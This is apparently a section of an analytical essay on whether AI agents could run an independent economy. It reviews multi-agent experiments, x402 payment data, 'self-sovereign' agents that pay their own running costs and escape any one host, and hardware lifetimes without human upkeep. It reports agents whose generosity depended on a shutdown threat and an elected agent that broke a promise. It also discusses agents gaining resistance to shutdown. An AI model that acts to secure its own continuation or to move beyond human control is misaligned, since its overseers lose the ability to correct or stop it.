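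The agents' generosity depended on the threat of shutdown. In four worlds, the experimenters displayed energy balances but let agents continue at zero. Those worlds had 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where agents shut down at zero. Nearly all of the drop came from the two worlds that used GPT models, so the result may not hold for other models.

However, a similar experiment supports the result. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five small models earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions. In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never gave any away, while those told to maximise the group's total often did, mostly to restart the two largest models, which kept running out. One agent spent 29 per cent of its turns on donations and itself shut down in two of the five runs. When Hansen and colleagues reduced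 the larger models' energy use so that none ran out, donations stopped under both instructions.

### Votes for work

In six of Zhang and Shang's main worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to decide who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and a program assigned the puzzles at random.

Zhang and Shang compared the two by measuring how unequally the agents shared work and energy. They averaged the Gini coefficients for each, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and a value close to 1 means one party has nearly everything. This average was 0.085 higher when the elected agent had real power. If power made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty (p = 0.025). Almost all of the gap came from energy, because the elected agents gave themselves more of the work. They also left fewer puzzles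 unassigned than the random program did, and the longest any agent went without work was shorter.

Candidates also made political deals when the winner had real power. They made ten promises of work in the worlds where the winner could keep them, and none in the others. They kept four of the ten. One candidate promised an agent a task in return for its support, won, and gave the day's three tasks to others. It then admitted in a message that it had broken its promise.

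This trade in votes is probably the clearest case of agents creating an institution that nobody had described to them. But the experimenters had created the elected office, and the simulation carried out whatever the elected agent decided. Among the twelve firms, the power firm is in a similar position because it can choose whose chips run. If the simulated elections are a guide, the other firms would start bargaining for its favour as soon as electricity ran short.

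### IOUs that never became money

Imas and Krishnan, an economist and a technology writer, asked whether AI agents need money at all. Their agents each started with one good and wanted another. With 12 agents and random wants, if agent A wants agent B's good, the chance that B wants A's is only one in eleven, so most trades need a chain of several swaps. People find such chains too hard to arrange, but AI agents might have been able to arrange them.

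They did not. The experimenters then added other institutions in turn:

| What the experimenters supplied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Barter only | Worked in very small groups; under half of trades succeeded with 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit, in the form of IOUs | Some trades went through, but the system did not scale up |
| Money and an exchange with bids and offers | All trades succeeded, and much faster |

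In the third set-up, agents could have accepted each other's IOUs and passed them on as payment, which could have turned the IOUs into money. The agents could explain in conversation why this was sensible, but they did not do it. Rohit Krishnan told a reader that individual trades started but went no further unless the agents were explicitly told to use money.

Much cruder programs have learned to accept goods they don't want so that they can trade them later. In 1990 the economists Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent tested such programs in Kiyotaki and Wright's model, where no two traders want each other's goods. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds their experiments. Each type of trader has a set of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 1 and my partner holds good 3, offer to trade". When several rules fit, the strongest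 one acts. A rule gains strength when it leads to a payoff, and it passes part of the gain back to the rule that acted before it. A rule for a trade with no immediate benefit can therefore gain strength if that trade makes a later, useful one possible.

The rules start out equal or random. Over time, traders learn to accept whichever good is cheapest to store, even if they never consume it, and also a token with no use. These programs had never read anything about money, so machines can arrive at it without copying people. But they had the advantage of learning from every trade, whereas language models don't normally change their underlying network as they trade. Knowing why money would help apparently doesn't replace learning, over many rounds, that accepting a particular IOU benefits them.

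The second premise is that agents can use money no state backs. This requires only that agents use a token once they have one, which Imas and Krishnan's exchange suggests is easy. Agents may still need somebody, human or not, to announce what the money is.

### Prices that hardly move

A market also has to respond when conditions change. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned a business. The experimenters supplied the currency, the starting prices and a stream of tourists.

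Multiplying the number of tourists by twelve raised business revenue to 4.6 times its former level, but wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could have been chance. Owners could change prices at any time, but they repriced only about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 items on sale. In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two weeks later they still had 96.7 per cent of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

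The town's economy did change, but slowly. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start (a correlation of 0.96). In the single run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75. Every result that Regmi and colleagues measured changed when they switched to another model, and both models were small, so stronger agents might well set prices more actively.

Prices that don't move would be a serious problem for the twelve firms. Suppose half of the solar panels fail. If the power firm doubles its price, the firms with the least valuable work will switch off first. If it keeps the price the same, as the shopkeepers in Pokhara would, somebody has to choose which chips run. An urgent repair to the inverters could lose power while another firm runs a forecast that nobody needs.

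Agents also have to know what to bid. *MarketBench* (2026) tested this and found that models misjudge which tasks they can complete. Giving a model a short summary of its past results helped, but its estimates were still far from accurate. In a follow-up blog post, *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan notes that some models are overconfident and others underconfident.

His follow-up experiment found that a market can work quite well despite bad bids. Three models bid for 15 tasks, a judge scored the answers, and another model could try if the first failed. The market averaged 7.2 points out of 10 and cost $1.34. A leading model that split up the tasks and managed three others scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. A strong model working alone matched the market's score for $1.69. The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second independent attempt helped more than a good plan. On coding tasks,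 no model bid in 4 of the market's 15 runs.

### Markets with the rules built in

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and MIT, describes the most elaborate designed market. Its payment rule is much like the one in the 1990 money experiments. At each step of a problem, agents that judge themselves suitable bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If the final answer is right, the last agent collects a reward.

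Suppose a planner wins the first step with a bid of 2 and an executor wins the second with a bid of 5. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, gaining 3. If the answer is correct, the executor receives 10, gaining 5 after its bid. If the answer is wrong, it loses the 5 it bid. Agents also pay regular rent, and those with negative balances go bankrupt. The system replaces them with corrected versions of themselves or with variations on the richest agents.

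On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run raised accuracy from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. A single copy of the same model, without the restrictions placed on the market's agents, scored 51.9 per cent. The average run reached 43.9 per cent, so on average the market did worse than the single copy. It did better on questions about company finances, averaging 52.5 per cent against the single copy's 45.0.

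Most of the gain on those finance questions seems to have come from replacing bankrupt agents with corrected versions, and relatively little from the auction. Accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent when the auction was removed, and to 26.0 per cent when bankrupt agents were not replaced with corrected versions.

These agents also had less freedom than traders in an ordinary market. The designers set each agent's bid by a fixed rule. A new agent bid slightly above its highest rival, which guaranteed it one chance to act, and its bid never changed after that. Agents could spend their virtual money only on the right to act. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Harvard's account of the project, John (2026) acknowledges that humans still design the rules. One of the researchers hopes that later agents will propose their own.

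Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods, held in December 2025, in which AI agents had far more room to bargain. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without asking for approval. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents listed over 500 items, haggled in ordinary language, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

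In parallel versions of the market whose deals nobody carried out, some participants had Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent, a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

At the end, the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them. Anthropic had promised beforehand that the deals would go through, so the agents didn't have to account for the risk that a seller wouldn't deliver. One agent, whose owner had told it to buy itself a present, paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The company keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf, but the model neither legally owns nor controls them.

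### Will agents punish a cheat?

Group punishment keeps traders honest only if somebody is willing to punish. *Internal vs. External* (2026) examined this with a game in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, but each does better by letting the others pay. When groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules, they were reluctant to include penalties for members. One group required every player to contribute at least 1 per cent of its wealth and treated the rule as if it enforced itself, although nothing in the simulation enforced it.

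A separate optimisation program that searched for effective rules found a harsher one, which required agents to spend a token of their own to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. So a group of agents might need a designer, or a lot of bad experience, before it adopted the kind of boycott the Maghribi traders seem to have used.

There is some evidence that agents on Moltbook sanction each other informally. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with potentially risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that warned against them or appealed to norms, without any central moderator. But an agent gives up almost nothing by posting a disapproving reply, whereas it would lose a customer by joining a boycott.

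Agents may also behave alike without sharing a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) therefore uses a similar game but privately asks each agent in every round what it expects the others to do and what they think is appropriate. These questions come closer to testing for an institution in Hindriks and Guala's sense than counting matching moves would.

### Were the agents copying people?

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about markets, elections and debt, so their trade could be re-enactment, and some of it clearly is. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 150,000 Moltbook agents, which formed communities around travel, among other topics. In Anthropic's market, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

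Zhang and Shang tested for this by replacing political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols while keeping the same powers. Transfers barely changed, from 41 in the original worlds to 47 in the four matching relabelled ones, but promises of work fell from 9 to 2 and loans from 12 to 1. With so few worlds, these drops could be chance, particularly as loans fell just as much when the only change was removing the instruction to survive. The results are at least consistent with agents helping each other because of the energy rules but making campaign promises partly because they recognise an election.

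Two results are hard to explain with a simple copying theory. The residents of simulated Pokhara hoarded a windfall that most people would partly have spent, and Imas and Krishnan's agents failed to create money even though they had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about it.

Copying human behaviour would not make an agent economy any less independent. People also learn to use money by watching others, and a loan works the same way whether the lender invented lending or read about it. But copied behaviour could fail in situations that human writing doesn't cover. An agent that knows how people respond to a bank run may have nothing similar to guide it in a market where a trader can make a thousand copies of itself overnight.

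### The software kept the promises

In these experiments the designers themselves supplied most of what institutional independence requires:

| Experiment | Supplied by the designers | Added by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agent worlds | Energy accounts, paid work, elections | Gifts, loans, votes in exchange for work |
| Barter and IOU test | Goods, IOUs, later money and an exchange | Direct swaps |
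| Pokhara simulation | Currency, jobs, shops, starting prices | A few price changes |
| Harvard and MIT's market | Auctions, bids, rent, bankruptcy | Specialised roles |
| Anthropic's office market | Budgets, a place to trade, guaranteed delivery | Offers, bargaining, prices |

The agents in the simulations could break promises, but they could not forge a balance or spend the same money twice. When an agent in Zhang and Shang's worlds gave away 2 units of energy, the software subtracted them from its account and added them to the recipient's, and no agent could interfere. The twelve firms would have to maintain an equally reliable ledger themselves, on computers that some of them might want to corrupt.

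These experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that agents can trade once somebody has given them accounts, a currency and reliably enforced rules. They provide weak evidence that agents would create these things themselves, and almost no evidence that agents could maintain them against cheats. The economies also never operated without human recognition, because the experimenters could have stopped any of them at will.

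A better test would have the agents run the ledger on their own machines and let some of them profit by falsifying it. It would last for months, long enough for a tribunal to lose its members' trust or for a currency to fail, and the experimenters would not repair anything. The agents would also need a way to earn a living from work that somebody outside the experiment wanted, since the agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds used up their starting energy much faster than they replaced it.

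## How independent are AI agents that already pay their own costs?

The argument's sixth premise is that agents can earn enough to pay their own costs, with no human sponsor. Zhang and Shang's simulated agents earned only about a quarter of the energy they used. Outside simulations, programs now make millions of small purchases a month without a person approving each one. The most widely used system for this is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its payments appear on public blockchains, so researchers can see how much money moves and, with more work, where it ends up.

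### From request to settlement

The web's standards include a code, 402, that means "payment required", but for decades hardly any website used it. x402 makes it a working step in a purchase. Suppose an agent wants to buy an automated check of some computer code for 40 cents. According to Coinbase's *How it works*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the check from the seller's server.
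2. The server replies that payment is required, and lists the price, the seller's address and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move 40 cents to that address and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks a *facilitator*, a separate payment service, to verify the authorisation.
5. The server runs the check.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the money, and the server sends the agent the result.

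The facilitator normally pays the blockchain's transaction fee. It can't change the amount or recipient of the agent's payment, because the agent's signature covers both.

The agent pays before it sees the result, so x402 doesn't protect it from a seller that delivers bad results. Sellers face risks too. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' reports of software that handed over finished work without collecting the payment.

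### Reconciling the counts

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, found 198.9 million, worth $52.7 million (Hodge, 2026, *Who’s Actually Paying?*). Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made an academic count in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger sum.

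| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Base | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 138 million | not given |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
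| Bitquery | Five, including Base | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

Chainalysis's and TRM Labs' figures differ mainly because Chainalysis covered one blockchain while TRM Labs covered three. Ling and colleagues' figures for Base and Solana add up to 186 million payments worth $53 million, close to TRM Labs' total. The remaining gaps probably come from different dates and lists of facilitators.

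Bitquery's $2.6 billion includes all payments made with the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses, even those unrelated to x402. Nearly nine tenths of the money went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Ling and colleagues found the same problem on Base, where these authorisations moved $772 million but known x402 facilitators handled only $44 million of it.

x402 has carried roughly $50 million since it began. In the 30 days to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,000 in total, an average of about 5.5 cents each.

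### Most of the buyers are not AI agents

It costs almost nothing to inflate these counts, since the facilitator pays the fees and one person can own any number of wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore traced who had funded each paying wallet on Base and where the sellers' takings went:

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed loop | 21% | 54% |
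| To another wallet in a group with linked funding or addresses | 64% | 17% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

Three wallets made 27 million of the payments to themselves in late 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, 337 wallets with a common funder made 31.6 million payments to one seller, which returned 98 per cent of its takings to that funder. Payments between wallets with linked funding could still be genuine, because a company that manages many customers' agents may fund all their wallets from one account, but they aren't evidence that independent agents are trading with each other.

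Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A payment to a real seller may still come from an ordinary script, so he then applied a loose test and a strict one for AI agents. A wallet passed the loose test if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. To pass the strict test, it also had to keep up that pattern for months and either appear in a public agent registry or pay more than one seller.

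Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, passed the tests. The true figure could be higher, because both tests exclude agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price. Even so, AI agents account for a small part of what people call agent payments.

### What they buy, and in what money

According to Grigera Naón, developers give agents budgets for computing power, up-to-date web data and code tools. An agent can also pay a more capable model for help. But Hodge found that much of the spending in late 2025 looked like speculation in new tokens, and that AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

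There are far fewer sellers than listings. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues traced them to 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had received at least one payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

Nearly all the money is USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Hodge's analysis, which allowed for any currency, found that USDC made up 99.6 per cent of the value. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports Circle's own figure for agent payments as 98.8 per cent.

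Agents could use money that no state backs, but they rarely do at present. Allen and colleagues point out that stablecoins give agents a predictable unit for prices, unlike the volatile coins native to most blockchains. Sellers also have bills to pay in dollars. However, Circle can freeze the tokens of an agent that uses its stablecoin.

### When does an agent break even?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running, and acts online without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

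1. A person supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money, and can end it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent controls its own funds and covers its running costs, but still depends on a particular host.
3. The agent no longer depends on any one host.
4. The agent can also revise its strategies and code as conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period is at least as large as its operating cost:

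E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

An agent that covers its own costs pays for model time, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose the seller of the 40-cent code check is itself an agent. Each attempt costs 20 cents in model time and 5 cents in outside data. One attempt in five fails, so 100 finished checks take 125 attempts on average.

| Per day, with 100 sales | |
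|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.00 |
| Model time for successful checks | −$20.00 |
| Outside data for successful checks | −$5.00 |
| Server | −$3.00 |
| Transaction fees | −$0.75 |
| 25 failed attempts | −$6.25 |
| **Surplus** | **$5.00** |

The agent earns 8 cents per sale before paying for the server, so it needs 38 sales a day to break even. If two attempts in five failed, it would lose $5.42 a day instead of making $5. It also depends on the prices set by whoever sells it model time. At 30 cents per attempt, it would lose money on every sale.

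Breaking even on average isn't quite enough to make an agent independent. If sales stopped, an agent with $30 in its wallet could pay for its server for only ten days. After that, it would again need a sponsor to top up the wallet.

### What agents actually earn

Qu and colleagues thought in April 2026 that agents could not yet support themselves reliably. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure is a poor guide to today's agents because the length of the tasks that leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to METR, a research organisation whose work Allen and colleagues cite. At that rate, task length would have grown about fourfold between the freelance test and the end of 2026.

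Agents can also be cheap to run. Qu and colleagues cite one model that, according to its maker, costs about $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous work. They also cite a developer's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At $1 an hour, that income would just cover the agent's costs, but it might not last once others copied such a simple method.

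Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in only $2.50 in all of August 2026, less than the agent in the example pays for one day of server time. Of the sellers that received a payment in July, fewer than 6 per cent received another in August. Many of the others were probably abandoned experiments, because about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later. But even a busy seller can earn little, since a thousand payments at Base's median price of 0.6 cents bring in $6.

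These figures leave out agents that earn money through ordinary companies, freelance sites or trading accounts. They also include human-run businesses that sell to agents, so they measure the market open to an agent on x402 rather than the skill of AI agents in general.

The flow of money is more revealing, and it suggests that most of today's paying agents are at the first level, spending an allowance. If many agents paid their costs from what they earned, their wallets would both receive and make payments, and money would pass from one agent to the next. Ling and colleagues found almost none of this on Base, where money mostly goes from a group of paying wallets to one seller, and different sellers rarely share customers. An agent might use separate wallets for earning and spending, which would hide some circulation. But Grigera Naón also reports that about 90 per cent of qualifying active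 wallets received another deposit within 30 days, which Chainalysis takes as a sign that developers are funding ongoing work.

The twelve firms would need a far bigger market than AI agents have provided through x402. If the firms rented out all 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, they would take in $480,000 a day. Hodge's upper estimate for everything agents have spent through x402 is $1.9 million, which would pay for about four days of those rentals. For now, the firms would need customers who are people or human-run companies.

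Better agents might not solve this, because anyone who can rent the same model can offer the same service. Competition would then push the price of a code check down towards the 35 cents it costs to produce. An efficient agent could cover its costs at that price but save nothing, and much of the gain from its work would go to its customers and whoever owns the chips.

### Agents that sell tokens to stay running

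Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, comes closer to the second level. Hu and Fangting describe its agents as language models that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, and launch crypto tokens to pay their running costs. The agents also produce successors. They run in trusted execution environments, so even the people who deployed them can't access their keys. In an earlier study of the system, some agents survived in the market and others died out.

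Spore.fun is evidence that software can raise money for its own computing. But Qu and colleagues note that most such systems have a single source of income, typically "meme coins", tokens that people buy largely as a joke or a bet. A change in one platform's rules could end that income. The agents also don't have to produce anything useful to get it, so Spore.fun is little evidence of whether an agent can support itself by selling its work. And its tokens bring in money only while buyers, presumably mostly people, think they are worth having.

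### Automation and autonomy

A wallet gives an AI agent *automation*, the ability to pay without asking a person each time. Companies that sell wallets for agents often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, but Allen and colleagues argue that this confuses two meanings of the word. An AI system has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. A program has *execution autonomy* if other people can't tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet doesn't give an agent either kind of autonomy.

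Automation doesn't require a blockchain either. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes a Visa tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that blockchains can be harder to censor than banks and can treat an agent's payment like anyone else's. This advantage is much weaker with USDC, because its issuer can refuse to honour particular tokens even if the blockchain is neutral.

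Qu and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since an agent at their second level has its own income and can still lose its host. They disagree with the survey mainly about what happens later. They expect income, together with the abilities at the higher levels, to turn automated payment into something more independent. The survey also takes that possibility seriously as a risk, but doesn't treat a wallet as evidence that this has happened.

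### Who has to cooperate for one payment?

Even the 40-cent purchase usually relies on a long list of human-run services:

- the companies that run the buyer's and seller's models;
- the cloud companies that host both agents;
- the facilitator that verifies and submits the payment;
- Base, which TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) describes as controlled by Coinbase;
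- Circle, and the banks that hold the dollars behind USDC;
- the internet and electricity companies that keep all of these connected and powered.

Some of the services these agents depend on are easier to replace than others. The largest facilitator on Base handles 64 per cent of payments, but according to Circle's guide to x402, a server can also verify payments directly. Agents could move to another blockchain or agree on another token, and the twelve firms could do without all the payment companies by using their own ledger. They could also run openly available models on their own chips.

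Replacing the cloud company is harder. Its bill covers electricity, the technicians who replace failed parts and, eventually, the next generation of chips. An agent that pays this bill from its own earnings no longer needs a sponsor, but it needs the technicians as much as before. The twelve firms have their own power plant and servers, so they don't pay a cloud company, but they must find another way to get repairs done.

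## How long would power and chips last without human upkeep?

The argument's seventh premise is that power plants and chips last long enough without human upkeep for machines to replace them. Suppose the twelve firms lose all human labour and every delivery on the same day. They keep their 10,000 chips, their solar and battery plant, and some robots that can move parts between racks, but they cannot make new parts.

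### Losing the grid

An AI system running on the public grid would probably lose power within a day. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, according to The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, and many would shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours if nobody responded. According to National Geographic's zombie scenario, fossil-fuel plants would stop within 24 hours without new deliveries. Nuclear plants can run for about 500 days between refuellings, but they normally shut down when the grid around them fails.

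The twelve firms have their own solar plant, so they can keep running after the grid fails if somebody has set up the plant to work without it. Solar plants use inverters to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. Many inverters switch off when the grid goes down, to protect people repairing the lines, so the firms would need inverters that stay on.

Solar panels lose roughly half a per cent of their output each year. The firms' panels would still supply about 18 of the original 20 megawatts after twenty years, if the robots washed them and storms didn't break too many. Inverters and batteries often wear out after 10 to 15 years. The firms could still compute during the day without batteries, but they would have to rewire the plant if the inverters failed.

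### The half-life of a chip stock

The simplest model of the firms' chips assumes that a constant fraction λ of the working ones fails each year. If the firms start with N₀ chips, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt),

and half are gone after (ln 2)/λ years.

A common estimate of λ comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024, on 16,384 chips. In 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it 72 times. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this to an annual rate:

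(148 + 72)/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 0.09.

At a loss rate of 9 per cent a year, half the chips would be gone in about 7.7 years. The twelve firms would have roughly 1,650 left after twenty years.

Newer clusters have higher failure rates if every kind of failure counts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 22 per cent per chip per year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's data that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or 29 per cent per chip per year.

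Some chips failed at a much lower rate in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered its cabinets from below, so the lowest chips were the coolest. In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 90 per cent of the lowest chips still worked after six years, according to Goedecke in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. That implies a loss of less than 1.8 per cent a year.

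| Source | What it counts | Rate per chip per year | Half gone after | Left of 10,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedecke, on Titan's coolest chips | Failed chips | Under 1.8% | Over 38 years | About 7,000 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Llama 3 | Interruptions from chips and their memory | 9% | 7.7 years | About 1,650 |
| Lablup | All recorded failures | 22% | 3.1 years | About 110 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | All interruptions | 29% | 2.4 years | About 30 |

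The last two columns treat every failure as the permanent loss of a chip. This is too pessimistic for the bottom three rows, because many of the failures were temporary and some had nothing to do with the chips.

### Faults that a restart can fix

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful data on permanent losses, from a 128-chip cluster built entirely from second-hand parts and run for a year. Of its 58 faults, 50 needed only a restart or a reset. The other eight required new parts: one AI chip, two network cards and five of the ordinary processors that run the servers.

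One failed chip in 128 is a loss of 0.8 per cent a year. A single failure is weak evidence, and the true rate could easily have been 4 per cent. Cao and colleagues had also stress-tested the chips and rejected the poor ones before starting.

The five failed processors would be a bigger problem for the twelve firms. The cluster had 32 processors, each connected to four AI chips, so these failures could have put 20 good chips out of use. At that rate, half the processors would fail in about four and a half years. Robots could move the disconnected chips into servers with empty slots, but the number of usable chips would then depend on how long the processors lasted.

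Software already handles most temporary faults. When a chip on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has a serious error, operators reboot the server. If that fails, the server stays out of use until somebody replaces the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a memory fault that lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. AI agents could probably do this monitoring well.

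AI agents would have more trouble with repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failing at 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 chips in which software recovered from many failures, but server repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

### Making the chips last

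The model's constant failure rate is only an approximation. Failures tend to cluster in bad machines. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. Once the worst machines are gone, the failure rate may fall for a while. It should eventually rise as solder joints crack and circuits wear, but large AI clusters are too new to show when.

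Chips last much longer when they are kept cool. Even in the best-cooled part of Titan, only just over 60 per cent of the highest chips survived six years, which corresponds to a half-life of about eight years. *SSH-Net* (2026), using records of more than 30,000 Titan chips, also finds that those in the top section of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom. The firms could run their chips more slowly to keep them cool, which would give them less computing now but more later.

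The firms could also keep most of their chips switched off. If they ran 1,000 of their 10,000 chips at a time and lost 9 per cent of those each year, they would need 90 replacements a year, and the 9,000 spares would last a century. This assumes that stored chips don't deteriorate, which is too optimistic over such a long period. Running so few chips would also leave the firms with a tenth of their computing power from the first day.

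Microsoft's *Project Natick* tested a data centre that nobody could enter, with 864 servers in a sealed tube of dry nitrogen on the seabed off Scotland. Microsoft planned for such a unit to run for up to five years without maintenance. The test lasted about two years, and 0.7 per cent of the servers failed, compared with almost 6 per cent of a group on land, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers*. The land group had only 135 servers, eight of which failed, so the exact ratio between the failure rates is uncertain.

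The result suggests that ordinary servers can run very well without technicians, and perhaps better than with them, because nobody accidentally loosens a cable. But the whole tube used 240 kilowatts, or less than 300 watts per server, while a server with eight of the firms' chips uses about 16,000 watts, including its share of the cooling. The seabed servers also got their electricity and network connection from the shore, where people maintained both.

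### What the chips share

So far this section has covered chips that fail individually. But the firms' chips also share pumps, network switches, storage and a power system, and a failure in any of these could stop thousands of working chips at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in two and a half years, none of which began with an AI chip. Cui and colleagues attribute three to the network, two to the file system, two to maintenance and one to a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

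Shared equipment fails in different ways:

- If cooling stops, chips have to shut down within minutes or overheat. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for a job on about 32,000 chips, but the site had people to maintain it.
- Network faults stop any job that needs all the chips at once. *MCCL* (2026) gives an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would fail in less than half an hour. For 10,000 chips this is about four and a half hours. Firms that serve many small customers separately would hardly notice one broken link.
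- Storage holds the models and the ledger, so losing it could be worse than losing chips. A fault in the built-in software of some of Meta's drives left them unable to save new data. If the firms keep every copy on the same kind of drive, such a fault could affect all the copies.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a shared failure that the robots can't repair. The expected number of working chips is then

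10,000e^(−(0.09 + 0.05)t),

which halves in 5.0 years instead of 7.7. But the average describes neither likely outcome. After twenty years there is a 37 per cent chance that the site still has about 1,650 working chips, and a 63 per cent chance that it has stopped altogether.

The firms could reduce this risk by dividing the site into four parts, each with its own pumps, power and network. If each part has the same 5 per cent risk and they fail independently, the chance that all four have stopped after twenty years is about 16 per cent. A software fault common to all four would undo much of the benefit.

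In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) applies the same principle to a data centre in space with no crew. His one-megawatt design has ten separate units and one in reserve, and robots do the repairs. He calculates about 70 replacements a year for failed or worn-out parts, plus more than 300 planned upgrades. The firms could skip the upgrades, but at his rate a 20-megawatt site would still need about four replacement parts a day. This is only a rough guide, because space is harsher than a building, his figures come from a model, and his robots get regular deliveries.

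### Where replacement chips come from

The firms can delay getting new chips, but they will eventually need them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chip factories also need very pure silicon, chemicals and gases, each with its own supply chain.

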